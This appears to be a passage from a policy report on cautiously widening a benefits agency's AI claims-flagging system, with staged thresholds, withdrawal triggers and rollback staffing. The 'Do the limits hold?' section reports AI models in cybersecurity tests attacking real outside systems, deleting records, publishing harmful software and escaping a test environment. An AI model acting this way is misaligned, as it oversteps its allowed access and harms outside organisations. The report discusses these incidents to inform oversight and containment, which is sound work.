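To address the objection that such a score creates false precision, the paper recommends that evaluators publish all six entries, work independently and report their disagreements. This answers the worry about averages, but it doesn't specify how long an appeal may take before an evaluator should change a 1 to a 0.

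Under the readiness framework of Legara and colleagues, by contrast, some gaps only limit a project to a pilot. The two approaches are easier to reconcile if the agency applies the six-part standard separately at each stage. The agency needs no appeal process while the system runs unseen, because no claimant's payment is affected, but it does need one if the system can delay a payment.

### A rule for widening the use

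The agency's specification allows at most one wrongful flag per 1,000 complete claims from eligible people. The next table gives a possible rule for widening the system's use. Its case numbers count only such claims, and the pilot region receives 20,000 of them a year.

| Stage | Number of cases | Condition for moving on | Trigger for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 20,000 claims across the state | At most 12 wrongful flags | None, since no claimant is affected |
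| Advice only | 5,000 claims, plus 300 planted errors | Caseworkers catch at least 80 per cent of the planted errors | They catch fewer than half in any month |
| Limited decisions with review | 20,000 claims in one region, for at most a year | At most 12 wrongful flags | A 13th wrongful flag, four in one week, or 20 flags of any kind in one day |
| Wider use | 20,000 claims in each new region | At most 12 wrongful flags before adding another region | The same weekly and daily triggers in each region, adjusted for its size |

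A system exactly at the permitted error rate would produce an average of 20 wrongful flags in 20,000 claims, and would have about a 4 per cent chance of producing 12 or fewer. A system with half that error rate would pass 79 per cent of the time. But it would have to pass the same test in both the unseen stage and the pilot, which it would do only about 63 per cent of the time. Adding stages therefore rejects more bad systems, but also more good ones. The agency could let a rejected system try again on fresh claims, as long as it recorded every attempt.

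The weekly trigger is meant to catch errors that occur in clusters, such as those that follow a change in a large employer's payslips. If errors were independent, a system with the permitted error rate would set off the trigger by chance in about 3 or 4 per cent of year-long pilots. Caseworkers may take ten days to discover that a flag was wrong, but the daily trigger is faster because it counts all flags, right or wrong. If the region normally has about six flags a day, 20 in one day would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

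Wrongful payments need their own limit. Caseworkers see every claim the system flags, but they see none of the claims it passes unless the agency sends them a random sample.

The state auditor should check the counts, and the director should sign each decision to widen the system's use. The claims manager on duty should be able to stop the system without asking the director, who may be reluctant to halt a project they approved. Restarting it should require approval from both the director and the auditor.

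A new version of the model should go back to the unseen stage. A vendor may change the model without telling the agency. *Silent Updates* proposes rules that would require providers to disclose an update when it changes a model's behaviour in certain ways. The agency can also run the same few hundred old claims every week and investigate any decision that changes.

### Do the limits hold?

Four incidents at Anthropic show that keeping a system in research doesn't necessarily confine it. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic described the fourth incident in September.

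| Model | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four test runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and it obtained company data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and it gained access to a security company's database |
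| An internal research model | It broke into another company's systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real |

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. It found three the next day but did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

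In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty operations. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. Its tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe. Both explanations matter, but an institution can act more easily on the operational one. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

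Isolation can fail too. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 had internet access by design in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Only the model's instructions and its own judgement could have kept it from attacking outsiders, and they failed to do so.

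Calling a deployment "research" can also reduce the legal checks on a system without reducing what the system can reach. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The OMB memorandum likewise excludes research unless its purpose is to develop AI applications for an agency. These exemptions are reasonable when a study can't affect anyone, but someone has to check that this is true.

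Before the trial, the benefits agency's engineers should log in with the system's account and try to change a payment record and open an outside website. They should also submit a claim from the wrong region, and a 101st claim when the daily limit is 100. They should repeat these tests after maintenance, since a limit that worked before may no longer work. Somebody should also read the logs during the trial. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped to reveal its problem sooner.

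### California narrows Waymo's permit

California recently narrowed the use of Waymo's driverless cars by banning them from freeways, effective 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, which Waymo said caused no collisions or injuries. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted because similar incidents had occurred in May and earlier corrections had not worked. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May and later resumed them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that a June recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. After the November order, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in the other states where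 it offered them.

The DMV left the cars on city streets. Under the rules it adopted in April, it can restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. This lets it respond to a particular fault without ending the whole service. It can still take stronger action. The California State Assembly notes that another company, Cruise, lost its permits for driverless testing and commercial service.

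The order had a clear cause and came before anyone was hurt, which makes it a good model for an agency's withdrawal triggers. The return to freeways after May is a less encouraging example. Waymo's overall injury record was excellent, but it was little evidence of whether the cars would recognise a closed lane. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Showing that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without a mistake, though Waymo could stage many of them on a test track.

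If driverless cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban will also make some passengers' journeys more dangerous. Waymo's published comparison doesn't show whether driverless cars are safer there, because its figures for human drivers leave out freeways.

### Small steps and lost staff

Waymo's territory has grown through decisions that the public can see. California's DMV enlarged it in November 2025, and Waymo still needed a second agency's approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. An office system can grow without any such decision. A manager might raise its daily limit by 10 per cent, which seems too little to need a review, but ten such increases would bring the limit to 2.6 times the original.

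The OMB memorandum requires reassessment after a "significant modification", which includes a significant change in a system's scope or purpose. Several small changes might together amount to a significant one even if none does alone, so the agency should compare every proposed change with the use it originally authorized rather than with the most recent use.

Widening a deployment also makes it harder to withdraw. If the agency receives 100,000 claims a year and each takes a caseworker half an hour, it needs about 33 caseworkers to handle them all. Suppose the system spreads to every region and the agency keeps only five caseworkers, enough to read the flags and check a sample of the payments. If it then has to stop the system and needs six months to hire and train replacements, 50,000 claims will arrive in that time and the five can decide 7,500, leaving a backlog of 42,500. To avoid that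 backlog, an official may well leave a faulty system running even when the withdrawal trigger requires stopping it.

If a fault came with an update, the agency could restore a copy of the previous version. For other faults, it needs people to process the claims. Seven trained caseworkers on loan from other departments could take over one region with 20,000 claims a year, which is enough if the fault affects only that region. A fault in the model itself would probably affect every region that uses the system. Before extending the system to another region, the agency should work out how many people it would need to take over all of them, and subtract the cost of keeping those people available from its expected savings.
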